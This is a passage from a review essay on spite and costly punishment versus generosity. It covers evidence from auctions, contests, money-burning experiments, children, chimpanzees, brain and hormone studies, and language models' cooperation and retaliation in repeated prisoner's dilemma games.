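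*Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, 2007) describes spite slightly differently, as a weighted average of one's own profit and one's competitors' losses. With two bidders, $s = 0.5$ corresponds to a weight of two thirds on profit and one third on the rival's loss. Both papers find that the number of bidders does not affect the bid, because extra rivals change by the same proportion the chance that a bidder's bid sets the price and the chance that a slightly higher bid would win.

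Outside the laboratory, a bidder may want a rival to overpay for purely commercial reasons. Morgan and colleagues mention spectrum auctions, in which a company that pays too much for its licences becomes a weaker competitor. The same formula applies, but the bidder expects to gain from the rival's loss, so the motive isn't spite.

### Spending to win a contest

People also spend money to beat a rival for a prize, as they do in lobbying or lawsuits. Suppose two players spend $x$ and $y$ to win a prize worth $V$, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. The loser doesn't get the money back. The first player's utility is

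$$\frac{Vx}{x+y} - x - s\left(\frac{Vy}{x+y} - y\right)$$

Her best choice satisfies

$$\frac{(1+s)Vy}{(x+y)^2} = 1$$

and if both players are alike, so that $x = y$, each spends $(1+s)V/4$. For a prize of 100, two selfish players spend 25 each and earn 25 on average. With $s = 0.5$, they spend 37.5 each and earn 12.5.

Spite has the same effect on spending here as a larger prize. A player who values winning itself at 50, on top of a prize of 100, also spends 37.5, so spending alone can't show whether she enjoys winning or wants the other player to lose.

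Concern about fairness can also increase spending. Herrmann and Orzen (2008), in *The appearance of homo rivalis*, studied spite in contests of this kind and showed that the overspending in earlier experiments was in theory compatible with fairness. Fehr and Schmidt's formula illustrates how. In a contest between two people with envy parameter $\alpha$ and guilt parameter $\beta$, each spends

$$\frac{V}{4}\times\frac{1+\alpha-\beta}{1+(\alpha-\beta)/2}$$

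With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.3$, they each spend 30 instead of 25 on a prize of 100. One of them has to lose, and they spend more to avoid it because they dislike being behind even more than they dislike being ahead.

### Other reasons for overbidding

In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, the usual explanation for high bids is risk aversion. A selfish bidder with a value of 0.4 bids 0.2 against one rival, which gives her a good profit if she wins but a large chance of losing. A risk-averse bidder bids more, giving up some of the profit for a better chance of winning. Morgan and colleagues prove that for any level of spite there is a level of risk aversion that produces exactly the same bids, so data from first-price auctions can't separate the two.

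Second-price auctions can separate spite from risk aversion, because a selfish person does best by bidding her value, whatever her attitude to risk. If everyone has a spite level of $s = 0.5$, the seller's expected revenue is 0.4 in a first-price auction and 0.5 in a second-price one. If people are instead risk-averse enough to make the same first-price bids, expected revenue in the second-price auction is only 0.33. The table gives the predictions for second-price auctions under four explanations.

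| Explanation | How much people overbid | Against a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Spite | Most at low values, not at all at the highest | They stop |
| Joy of winning | The same amount at every value | They continue, if beating a computer is fun |
| Risk aversion | Not at all | No change |
| Error | Less as they gain experience | They continue |

People bid above their values in second-price auctions, which counts against risk aversion as a complete explanation of overbidding. They overbid much less in English auctions, where the price rises openly until one bidder is left. Kagel, Harstad and Levin argued that bidders notice the mistake more easily in an English auction because they see the price pass their value. In a sealed second-price auction against a rival who bids his value, someone with a value of 0.4 who bids 0.55 loses money only 15% of the time, so she may never learn that she is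 bidding too much. Morgan and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why she overbids in the first place.

Their model explains the difference without assuming that bidders make mistakes. While three or more people remain in an English auction, someone who drops out doesn't set the final price, so a spiteful bidder can't gain by staying in past her value. She has a reason to overbid only when one rival is left.

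Morgan and colleagues proposed comparing bids against people with bids against machines. A difference would be hard to explain by risk aversion or error, but joy of winning could still explain it, because beating a person may be more enjoyable than beating a computer. A better test for joy of winning is how overbidding varies with the bidder's value. Bartling and Netzer (2016), quoted in Kirchkamp and Mill's *Spite vs. risk* (2019), conclude that spiteful preferences are an important cause of overbidding in second-price auctions.

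Some bidding also looks like retaliation. In *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, Nishimura and colleagues (2011) studied auctions in which bidders know each other's values. In their model, the bidder with the lower value overbids to make the other pay more, and the other responds by underbidding. Suppose the object is worth 40 to a woman and 80 to a man, and he expects her to bid 70. He could outbid her and make a profit of 10. If he bids 69, he gives up that profit, but she wins and pays 69 for something worth 40 to her. The experimental results broadly fit the model. High bids by people with low values may therefore show spite, while low bids by people with high values probably show negative reciprocity.

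### Raising the price for free

A bid in an ordinary auction always carries some risk of winning, so an experimenter can't tell how much harm the bidder intended. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) removed this risk in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, in which participants competed in groups of three in a series of 16 auctions. Each person made an initial bid, learned the highest initial bid, and then made a final bid at least as high as her first. Anyone who didn't win could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price. A bidder who preferred to wait for the fixed price could therefore raise her losing bid to just below the highest one, which took money from the winner at no risk to herself.

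Winners couldn't tell whether a high price came from competition or spite, so they couldn't know they had been victims of spite or retaliate against a spiteful bidder. In nearly 70% of the relevant decisions, people did either no harm or the most harm possible. They were also fairly consistent. Of 45 participants, five did the maximum harm every time they could, and six never did any.

This pattern would arise if each person put a fixed weight on the winner's payoff. When harming the winner is free, someone with even a slightly negative weight should do as much harm as she can, and someone with a slightly positive weight should do none. The experiment therefore shows whether a person's weight is negative, but not how negative it is.

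Confusion and envy, two other explanations for overbidding, fit these results poorly. Confusion should have faded over time, but spiteful bids were about as common in the last auctions as in the first, and the harm grew by about two percentage points of the possible maximum with each auction. Envy doesn't seem to have been the main motive, because a higher fixed price, which left the losers worse off compared with the winner, did not make them more spiteful. However, the people who did the maximum harm may have cared very little about it and seen no reason to hold back.

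### Spite measured apart from the auction

Kirchkamp and Mill measured spite separately and then compared it with bidding. They recruited 244 people in Jena, Germany, and used three measures of spite. The first was the questionnaire by Marcus and colleagues, and the second was a version of Kimbrough and Reiss's auction. In the third, participants chose between divisions of points. For example, a participant could take 100 points and leave a stranger 85, or give up as many as 15 of her points to reduce the stranger's total by up to 35. In three of the six choices, participants could reduce the stranger's points without giving up any of their own.

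Only 18% of participants ever hurt the stranger in the third task, and 12% paid to do so. The three measures were almost unrelated. The two that involved money correlated at 0.14, and the questionnaire correlated with them at 0.08 and 0.06. Many people who harm a rival in an auction apparently wouldn't harm a stranger when just dividing points, perhaps because an auction encourages them to see the other person as an opponent.

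The participants then took part in one of two kinds of auction. In the more informative kind, the higher bidder gets the prize and both bidders pay the lower bid. Risk-averse people should bid less than selfish, risk-neutral people at every value. Spiteful people should bid more, except when their value is very high. When values range from 0 to 100, the model implies that someone with a value of 50 bids 19 if everyone is selfish and 62 if everyone has a spite weight of 0.66.

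Kirchkamp and Mill found that people overbid at most values and underbid at the highest values, as the spite model predicts. Adding spite improved the fit significantly, with a best estimate of 0.66, while adding risk aversion did not improve it. Their measures of spite were also consistent with the bids. In the first-price auction, however, risk aversion was the better predictor.

An estimate of 0.66 is hard to reconcile with how participants divided points. At that weight, a person would give up points to hurt the stranger in at least two of the three choices that allowed it, but 88% of participants never did. Either the auction made people far more spiteful than they were when dividing points, or the estimate includes other motives, such as the enjoyment of winning.

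The models also assume that all bidders are equally spiteful. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) drops this assumption. In an ordinary second-price auction, a selfish person should bid her value no matter how spiteful her rivals are. If only about one person in eight is willing to pay to harm a stranger, spite can explain their overbidding, but widespread overbidding must have additional causes.

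### Burning a stranger's money

Money-burning games have no prize and no winner, so the joy of winning an auction can't explain the harm. A majority of Zizzo and Oswald's subjects burned money, and almost 40% of decisions in Abbink and Sadrieh's game were to burn it. Both rates are much higher than Kirchkamp and Mill's 12%. According to Watson and colleagues, earlier experiments had found that between 10% and 40% of people behaved spitefully, but had rarely made spite costly or offered altruism as an alternative. Someone who can only burn money or do nothing may burn it partly because the game seems designed for it.

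The rate also depends on who owns the money. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, had people earn bonuses by counting small pictures in a grid. Some could look up a language model's answer, which was always correct, and others could not. A new group of 491 people in the UK then received 40 tokens each, which they could spend to destroy the bonuses of people who had answered everything correctly. Each token spent removed five of the target's 100, and nobody gained from the destruction.

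| Tasks on which the target used the model | Share of the bonus destroyed |
|---|---|
| No access to the model | 10% |
| 0 of 5 | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 14% |
| 2 of 5 | 18% |
| 3 of 5 | 25% |
| 4 of 5 | 30% |
| 5 of 5 | 36% |

Niszczota and Grützner partly base their prediction on Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequality aversion, but that theory can't explain the rise from 10% to 36%. All the targets had earned the same bonus, so the gap between target and punisher was the same in every case. If people also counted the flat fees, the punishers had more than the targets (£2.65 against £2). People seem to have thought that the targets didn't deserve the money, since those who rated users of the language model as lazier also destroyed more of it (a correlation of 0.43).

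The targets had done nothing to the punishers and were allowed to use the model, so these fines count as antisocial punishment. But most of the fines look more like moral disapproval than spite. The 10% that people destroyed when the target had worked without any help is a better measure of spite, though some of that may reflect carelessness or misunderstanding. At least half of the participants destroyed nothing in that case.

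Some participants were generally more willing than others to destroy money. Differences between participants made up about 61% of the variation that remained after Niszczota and Grützner accounted for the target's use of the model and the participant's age, sex and experience with technology. The experiment didn't measure giving, so it can't show whether the people who burned the most were also the least generous.

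### Whether people who burn money are the least generous

Kirchkamp and Mill provide the most direct test of whether spite is the low end of altruism. They measured how people divided money with a stranger, using a standard task with different choices from those in their spite measure. People who scored higher on the three spite measures combined were less generous, with a correlation of −0.16 (95% interval roughly −0.28 to −0.04). This supports the view, but the relation is weak.

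Even if that view were exactly right, the correlation could not be close to −1, because so few people pay to do harm. If generosity followed a bell curve and the 12% at the bottom were the people who burn money, burning would have a correlation of −0.62 with generosity. If both measures had reliabilities of 0.5, the observed correlation would be −0.31, about twice what Kirchkamp and Mill found. The comparison is rough because their combined measure includes a questionnaire and an auction as well as choices about points.

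The three spite measures probably capture different things, not a single disposition that could be related to generosity. Kirchkamp and Mill report a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.12 across the three, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Random error might also lower agreement and hide a stronger relation with generosity. If error explained all of the disagreement, the true correlation would be about −0.48 or stronger. But the questionnaire and the choices about points were each fairly consistent internally, with alphas of 0.86 and 0.71, which makes this explanation less likely.

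The experiment by Dawes and colleagues is harder to explain with the single scale. Students could pay to raise or lower each other's random incomes, and 74% raised someone's income at least once while 68% lowered someone's at least once, so at least 42% did both. No fixed weight on other people's payoffs allows this, because paying 1 to raise someone's income by 3 requires a weight above 0.33, and paying 1 to lower it by 3 requires a weight below −0.33. Many of these students would count as generous if they met someone poor and as spiteful if they met someone rich.

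The single scale could still apply when two people start with the same amount and neither has provoked the other. Even then, there are likely to be some exceptions. In Zhao and colleagues' study, at least ten generous dictators also fined someone for an equal split, though ten out of 170 is few enough that carelessness could explain them. But people who harm strangers without provocation seem to be only slightly less generous than average, so a person's generosity is weak evidence about whether she would do it.

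## Evidence from children, other animals, brains and hormones

If giving and punishing are separate dispositions, one might appear earlier in childhood, exist in a species that lacks the other, or depend on a different part of the brain. But such a difference wouldn't prove that they are separate. A single concern for fairness could lead children to refuse unfair shares before they start sharing equally, because a small child finds it easier to turn down a bad deal than to hand over half her sweets. Two unrelated dispositions could also depend on the same hormone, so a shared hormone wouldn't prove that giving and punishing are one disposition.

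### Children

Young children seem to repay harm more reliably than they repay help. *Paying Back People Who Harmed Us but Not People Who Helped Us* (Chernyak, Leimgruber and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments with 330 children aged 4 to 8. The children played a game with four characters on a screen, whom they took to be other children. In one version, everyone except the child got a sticker, and then one player gave the child his. When children later had something to give, they did not favour the player who had helped them, even though they remembered who he was. When a player had harmed them, they did single him out for retaliation.

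These experiments measured whom the children chose, not how much they would sacrifice to help or harm someone, so they are evidence about retaliation but not about costly punishment. The younger children may have been able to return favours but not known that they were supposed to. Children didn't think the rule about repaying help applied to them until they were about 7. However, *Grudges come naturally to kids* (Chernyak, Blake and Dunham, 2019) reports that hearing a simple story about gratitude led younger children to start following the rule.

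Other experiments found that children return favours at 5 or 6. According to *Children Cheat to Return a Favor*, 5-year-olds sometimes put repaying someone ahead of being honest. In *Young children display an increase in prosocial donating* (Messer, Burgess and colleagues, 2017), paired children aged about 6 chose whether their partner got one reward or two, without giving up anything themselves. Their choices depended on how the partner had treated them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chernyak and colleagues, because a paired child who feels generous after a kindness has only the partner to be generous to. But it suggests that the age at which gratitude appears depends a lot on the test.

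Returning a kindness may also require a better understanding of other people than retaliating does. In *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity*, preschool children took a false-belief test, which checks whether a child understands that someone else can believe something untrue. Whether or not they passed, the children often rejected unfair ultimatum offers, and later gave less to others after receiving one. Only those who passed responded to a fair offer with a fair offer of their own. Retaliation therefore seems to develop with less understanding of other minds. This is a difference in ability, and both behaviours could still come from a single wish to treat people as they deserve.

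Children also give up rewards to deprive a child who has done nothing wrong. In *Children reject inequity out of spite*, McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken (2014) tested children aged 4 to 9 and adults. As Yale Daily News describes the experiment, a participant could take one Skittle while a partner got four, or refuse and leave both with none. In a second situation, the partner already had the four Skittles and kept them even if the participant refused. Someone who refuses out of frustration should do so equally often in both situations. McAuliffe and colleagues found that children refused more often when it deprived the partner, but adults did not.

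McAuliffe and colleagues attribute children's refusals of one Skittle when a partner gets four to spite, but envy explains them equally well. If refusing also removes the partner's Skittles, the child loses one Skittle and closes a gap of three. An envious child should therefore refuse if they mind each Skittle of disadvantage more than a third as much as losing one of their own (an envy parameter above 1/3). If the partner keeps the Skittles, refusing widens the gap to four, so envy gives no reason to refuse. The comparison with adults is also weak, because few adults care whether a stranger gets four Skittles.

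Frustration plays some part. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, children of all ages tested sometimes refused the smaller share even when there was no other child to receive the larger one, though they refused more often when there was. Only 8- and 9-year-olds refused the larger share, and only when a partner was present. Bueno-Guerra et al. (2016) found both kinds of refusal in 6-year-olds, so the ages at which they appear aren't fixed, but they also found that older children objected more to getting less than a partner.

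That last result fits poorly with the idea that spite is the low end of altruism. Children become more generous as they grow up. *Who is worthy of my generosity?* (Malti, Gummerum and colleagues, 2016) summarises earlier research in which most 8-year-olds share equally, while 4-year-olds tend to favour themselves. If each child simply gave more weight to other people's payoffs with age, refusals that hurt a luckier partner should become rarer over the same years, but they seem to become more common. These are averages for age groups, though, so they can't show whether the 8-year-olds who share are the same ones who refuse.

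### Chimpanzees and other animals

Chimpanzees retaliate, but mostly don't give food away. In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) gave 13 captive chimpanzees a rope that collapsed a table of food, putting the food out of everyone's reach. The chimpanzees collapsed the table in only 3% of trials when they were eating from it themselves. When they couldn't reach the food, they did so about 30% of the time, whether or not a neighbour was eating it (Kenneally, *Simian crime and punishment*). The figure rose to 50% when the neighbour had pulled the food away from them (Live Science, *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*).

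The difference between 30% and 50% is good evidence of retaliation, because the chimpanzee loses sight of the same meal in both cases and only the theft differs. The 30% seems to reflect frustration, since it was no higher when a neighbour benefited. But the victims of theft had already lost their food, so pulling the rope took only effort. Chimpanzees will evidently hurt a thief when they give up almost nothing by doing so, but this result doesn't show whether they would make a larger sacrifice to do it.

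*Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, by Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), tested this with 11 chimpanzees. The proposer chose between two trays of raisins by pulling one halfway, and the responder could pull it the rest of the way or leave it. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder. The table shows how often responders refused that offer for each alternative the proposer had.

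| Alternative tray (proposer, responder) | Times the proposer offered 8–2 | Share of 8–2 offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 39 | 5% |
| 2–8 | 45 | 7% |
| 8–2 | 53 | 11% |
| 10–0 | 29 | 14% |

People are most likely to refuse an 8–2 split when the proposer could have split the money equally, and least likely when the only alternative was to offer nothing. The chimpanzees' refusals showed a slight trend in the opposite direction, but the differences could be due to chance. The chimpanzees also rarely got angry, with displays and tantrums in under 2% of trials, compared with 40% when the same animals had lost food in the earlier study.

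A responder could refuse only by sitting still for a minute in front of a rod she was used to pulling. Responders accepted 14 of the 25 offers that gave them no raisins and the proposer ten. In separate trials, they left a useless rod alone only about 64% of the time. So some acceptances were probably habit, and responders could be somewhat more willing to refuse 8–2 offers than the table suggests.

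The dispute over these games is mostly about proposers. In 2013, Darby Proctor, Frans de Waal and colleagues reported that chimpanzees chose equal splits more often when a partner had to agree to them. But their responders never refused a selfish offer, so the result isn't evidence of punishment. Later work suggests that proposers share when they benefit from it. *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2021) found that proposers made fairer offers when responders had an alternative. Responders used the alternative to turn down unequal offers, but an ape that leaves a poor offer for another source of food isn't sacrificing anything to punish. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), two proposers competed for one responder, and their offers rose from trial to trial.

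Chimpanzees seem indifferent to sharing when it brings them no advantage. In *Chimpanzees do not take advantage of very low cost opportunities*, 17 of 18 chimpanzees were as likely to deliver food to an empty enclosure as to one with another chimpanzee in it. However, Warneken et al. (2007) found that chimpanzees would help a person they barely knew. They also return favours. In an experiment by Schmelz and colleagues (*Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*), one chimpanzee could take a safe reward or let a second chimpanzee decide what both of them got. Chimpanzees were more likely to feed a partner who had apparently given up the safe reward, but in follow-up studies they did not favour individuals they had seen help someone else.

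Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, let a chimpanzee watch one neighbour steal food from another, then gave the witness a chance to collapse the thief's table. Witnesses did so no more often than in neutral situations, though victims often did, Jensen told the broadcaster Hirshon. De Waal objects, in National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged*, that chimpanzees rarely get to remove another's food without taking it for themselves. *Human and nonhuman norms*, a review of punishment across species, cites reports of chimpanzees in more natural settings breaking up other individuals' fights. Stopping a fight may benefit everyone nearby, including the one who intervenes, so it isn't clearly third-party punishment.

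On this evidence, chimpanzees respond to how others have treated them, well or badly, but take little interest in how third parties are treated or what they have to eat. Retaliation can therefore exist without much generosity. The experiments don't establish that generosity can exist without much retaliation. Nor do they establish that the two are fully independent, since the same animals repay both theft and trust. Most of the experiments come from a few captive groups, and some individuals took part in several.

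Capuchin monkeys may be more envious. They collapsed a partner's table even when the partner merely had more food (Hathaway 2016, *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more*). *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* lists other evidence of aversion to unequal rewards in capuchins, macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins and dogs, beginning with a 2003 experiment in which capuchins refused cucumber after seeing a partner get a grape. But *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues 2024) pooled experiments in which animals could accept or reject a reward, and found no evidence that they object to getting less than others.

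The refusals are a poor measure of envy. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that an animal that rejects its cucumber usually leaves the partner with the grape, which makes the inequality worse. *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* (Engelmann, Clift and colleagues, 2017) attributes chimpanzees' refusals to disappointment with the human who could have given them something better. Hathaway's capuchins could take the food away from the partner, so the first objection doesn't apply to their behaviour, but this is a single study and doesn't show whether the monkeys that punished also shared less.

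### Brain activity and brain size

In the best-known brain study of punishment, published in 2004, Dominique de Quervain, Ernst Fehr and colleagues scanned about 15 men who had just lost money to a partner who abused their trust. The dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, was more active when the men could impose a real fine than when the punishment was only symbolic. Men with more activity there were willing to pay more to punish. The usual interpretation is that people enjoy punishing cheats.

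That interpretation infers a feeling from activity in a brain region, which researchers call reverse inference. The inference is weaker the more often the region is active when people feel no pleasure. Suppose the striatum is active in 80% of tasks that people enjoy and 40% of tasks that they don't. If the probability that punishing is enjoyable was 50% before the scan, the activity raises it only to 67%. The correlation with spending is also uncertain because the sample is small. With 15 people, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.85.

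A reward signal doesn't show what the punisher enjoys, which might be enforcing a norm, getting even or seeing a rival lose. Yamagishi and colleagues tried to separate these motives by measuring the brains of the Tokyo residents in their study. They called residents spiteful if they rejected unfair ultimatum offers but did not punish as third parties. These residents had a larger left caudate nucleus (part of the dorsal striatum) than those who did both. Yamagishi and colleagues infer that spiteful punishers look forward to their target's suffering, and that altruistic punishers act more deliberately.

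The evidence for this is thin. The difference was just significant under three ways of dividing up the brain (p-values of 0.035 to 0.044), but all three used the same people, so they don't count as replications. Judging by the test statistics, the type of punisher explains about 2% of the variation in caudate size. Another analysis corrected for multiple comparisons only within a small sphere around the point where the difference was largest, which makes a significant result easier to get. Yamagishi and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that a larger caudate is more active during punishment, and suggest that repeated behaviour could have enlarged it.

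They argue that caudate size reflects the type of punishment and not generosity in general, because it was not significantly correlated with prosocial behaviour. But that correlation was about −0.08 on two of the measures, and the difference between the two types of punisher corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. A sample of a few hundred people is too small to tell these apart.

The same study's behavioural data are much stronger. The table divides all 453 participants by the two kinds of punishment. The last row follows from the averages that Yamagishi and colleagues report for larger groups.

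| What they did | Number | Average prosocial score |
|---|---|---|
| Punished as third parties only | 61 | 0.53 |
| Punished as third parties and rejected unfair offers | 144 | 0.35 |
| Rejected unfair offers only | 119 | −0.33 |
| Neither | 129 | −0.29 |

The so-called spiteful punishers were about as prosocial as people who punished nobody. The scores imply a correlation of about 0.35 (95% interval roughly 0.27 to 0.43) between prosocial behaviour and whether people paid to punish anyone as a third party.

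This is the best evidence that some form of punishment goes with generosity. The link is about as strong as the one Zhao and colleagues found for third-party fines, and it comes from a larger and more varied sample. A general willingness to give up money can't easily explain it, because people who rejected offers also gave up money and weren't more prosocial. The result conflicts with that of Chierchia and colleagues, who found that third-party punishment was almost unrelated to cooperation. Their sample was smaller, but the difference is too large to be due to chance alone, so differences between the games probably explain part of it. For example, the Tokyo observers could remove four yen for each one they spent, and the researchers counted only fines on dictators who had given a third or less.

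### Serotonin and testosterone

Unlike brain scans, experiments that change a person's body chemistry can show what causes a behaviour. In 2008, Crockett and colleagues temporarily lowered serotonin in 20 volunteers by depriving them of the amino acid from which the body makes it. The volunteers rejected more unfair ultimatum offers than they did after a placebo, but no more fair ones. Their mood and judgements of fairness did not change.

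This shows only that serotonin affects one kind of retaliation. To show that retaliation and giving have different causes, the experiment would also have had to measure giving and find it unchanged. The effect may not be specific to retaliation either. The title of a 2010 paper by Crockett and others reports that impulsive choices and punishment "increase in tandem with serotonin depletion", so low serotonin could simply make people worse at resisting their impulses. However, El Zein, Seikus and colleagues (2020), in *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation*, found that 150 adults in London took longer to respond to an unfair offer when they punished it than when they let it pass, which one wouldn't expect if punishing were mostly a failure of restraint.

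Some evidence suggests that serotonin is involved in giving too. In *Variants at serotonin transporter and 2A receptor genes predict cooperative behavior differentially* (Schroeder, McElreath and Nettle, 2013), 184 students in Newcastle played ten rounds of a public goods game without punishment and then ten with it, under nearly the same rules as Herrmann and colleagues used. The table gives the predicted contributions, out of 20, for students with different versions of two genes that affect the serotonin system.

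| Gene and round | Carriers of one version | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Transporter gene, first round without punishment | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Transporter gene, last round without punishment | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Receptor gene, last round with punishment | 12.3 | 9.5 |

The transporter gene made much less difference once students could fine each other, and the receptor gene made a difference only then. The transporter gene may therefore be related to voluntary cooperation, and the receptor gene to fear of a fine. This would support the earlier point that contributions under threat are a poor measure of generosity. But Schroeder and colleagues analysed who contributed, not who imposed the fines. Studies linking single genes to behaviour in samples of this size have also often failed to replicate, and the students in each group influenced one another.

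Even if both results hold, they don't show that retaliation and cooperation share a cause in any useful sense. Serotonin acts throughout the brain, so it would likely affect both.

Some evidence on testosterone challenges the view that costly punishment and generosity are separate dispositions. An early study by Burnham found that men with high testosterone rejected more low ultimatum offers, which suggested that the hormone makes people aggressive. In 2016, Jean-Claude Dreher and colleagues gave 40 young men testosterone or a placebo before an ultimatum game in which the responder could also pay to punish or reward the proposer. The men who received testosterone were more likely to punish. After large offers, they were also more likely to reward the proposer, and they gave bigger rewards.

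A single change therefore increased both punishment and a form of giving, which we would not expect if the two were entirely separate. But rewarding a generous proposer is positive reciprocity, which differs from giving to a stranger who has done nothing. In Levine's model, testosterone would raise $\lambda$, how strongly a person responds to others' behavior, and leave basic altruism $a$ unchanged. Take a responder with $a = 0$. If her $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the weight she puts on a proposer's payoff goes from 0 to 0.4 if the proposer's altruism coefficient is 0.8, and from 0 to −0.4 if it is −0.8. She becomes kinder to the first proposer and harsher to the second, but no more generous in a dictator game.

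The experiment is consistent with that reading but doesn't establish it, and Dreher and colleagues interpret their results as a pursuit of status. Men who want to look important might spend freely on both punishing and giving. With only 20 men in each group, the experiment also had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Kaltwasser and colleagues' larger study found no robust relation between physical markers of testosterone and how people behaved in such games. Those markers are indirect, so a dose of the hormone could still have an effect, but the study gives little reason to think that differences in testosterone explain why some people punish and others give.

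### Anger and empathy

If empathy leads to giving and anger to punishing, as most people would guess, the two behaviours could vary separately because the emotions do. The chimpanzees fit this. They had tantrums and retaliated when someone stole their food, but when someone made them a poor offer they hardly ever had tantrums and did not retaliate. Weber and colleagues' free riders fit it too, since they were about as angry as the conditional cooperators and punished about as often.

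Empathy may not reliably predict giving, at least in children. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* asked children how they felt when they got four rewards and another child got one. Those who said they felt worse were no more likely to reject the unequal split afterwards. The children may have reported what they thought they ought to feel, or felt bad and kept the rewards anyway.

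The two emotions also affect each other. In a brain-scanning study published by Tania Singer and colleagues in 2006, men showed weaker empathic responses to the pain of someone who had played unfairly than to that of someone who had played fairly. A generous man's concern for others may therefore keep him from hurting people in general but not from hurting a cheat. This would help explain why, in most experiments, generous people punish about as much as others do.

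Empathy could even increase punishment when the victim is someone else. People who lose money can be angry about it without caring about others, but an observer has to care what happened to a stranger. Three-year-olds apparently do care, since they intervene as much when someone wrongs another person as when someone wrongs them, according to research reviewed in *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds*. The chimpanzees that watched a theft did not react, and in Tokyo the people who punished on a stranger's behalf were more prosocial than average. If empathy motivates punishment by observers, making people feel for the victim should increase third-party fines without changing how much people retaliate for their own losses.

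## Generosity and retaliation in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the same games as people if an experimenter describes the rules in writing and asks for a choice. One model can play hundreds of separate games without remembering earlier ones, so what it gives in one game can't affect how it punishes in the next. But it plays for points it can't spend, so its choices are only indirect evidence of what it would do with someone's real money.

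### Cooperation after a defection

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the instructions stated the number of rounds. All the models played against simple fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, also played against each other.

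The table shows how often six of the models cooperated right after the other player cooperated or defected, and how often they cooperated in the tenth and last round.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
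| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall cooperation rate (71.5%), yet it almost always defected after the other player defected. Across all 25 models, the rates in the first two columns have a correlation of −0.18 (95% interval roughly −0.53 to 0.24). A model's willingness to return cooperation is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will retaliate against a defection.

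Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and compares them to a strategy that punishes a single defection for the rest of the game. The figures don't establish that, because tit-for-tat also never cooperates straight after a defection, yet it resumes cooperating as soon as the other player does. Testing for a grudge would require looking at rounds in which a player who once defected has gone back to cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro also differ by only a few cooperative choices, about 8 out of 179 compared with 5 out of 181, because the most advanced models played each combination of game and opponent only once. The evidence is better for Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated after a defection only about 6 times out of 1,875.

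These results may not hold for later models. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. The newest models in the comparison were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Good play or a wish to hit back

In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In any prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does, so defecting after a defection isn't costly punishment.

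Returning cooperation and answering defection with defection also scores well over the whole game. Against an opponent who always defects, ten rounds of cooperation score 0 points, while tit-for-tat scores 9. Against an opponent who plays tit-for-tat, constant defection scores 14, constant cooperation scores 30, and cooperating until the last round scores 32. A model that cared only about its score would have reason to play this way, so Claude Opus 4.6's low rate of cooperation after defections does not show whether it is inclined to retaliate.

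The last round is more informative about generosity, because cooperating then can't earn anything later. A model that cooperates with a cooperative partner in that round gives up 2 points so that its partner gets 3 more. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most last rounds, but Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate dropped from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth, and GPT-4.1's dropped from 47% to 1.5%. Their earlier cooperation looks like a way to earn more points in later rounds. Claude's last-round cooperation might be generosity, but Affonso points out that Claude might also just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

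The last round of a prisoner's dilemma doesn't test retaliation in a similar way, because harming the other player is still profitable. A test of retaliation would have to let a model pay to fine the other player when it has nothing to gain later. Affonso included a third-party punishment game. The paper doesn't report how often each model punished, but the data are public, so someone could compare each model's fines with its gifts in the dictator game.

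### Models that can pay to punish

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) measured both giving and punishing in five pairs of models. Each pair has one model that answers directly and a reasoning version that first works through the problem in writing. All ten models played each of three giving games and three punishing games 100 times.

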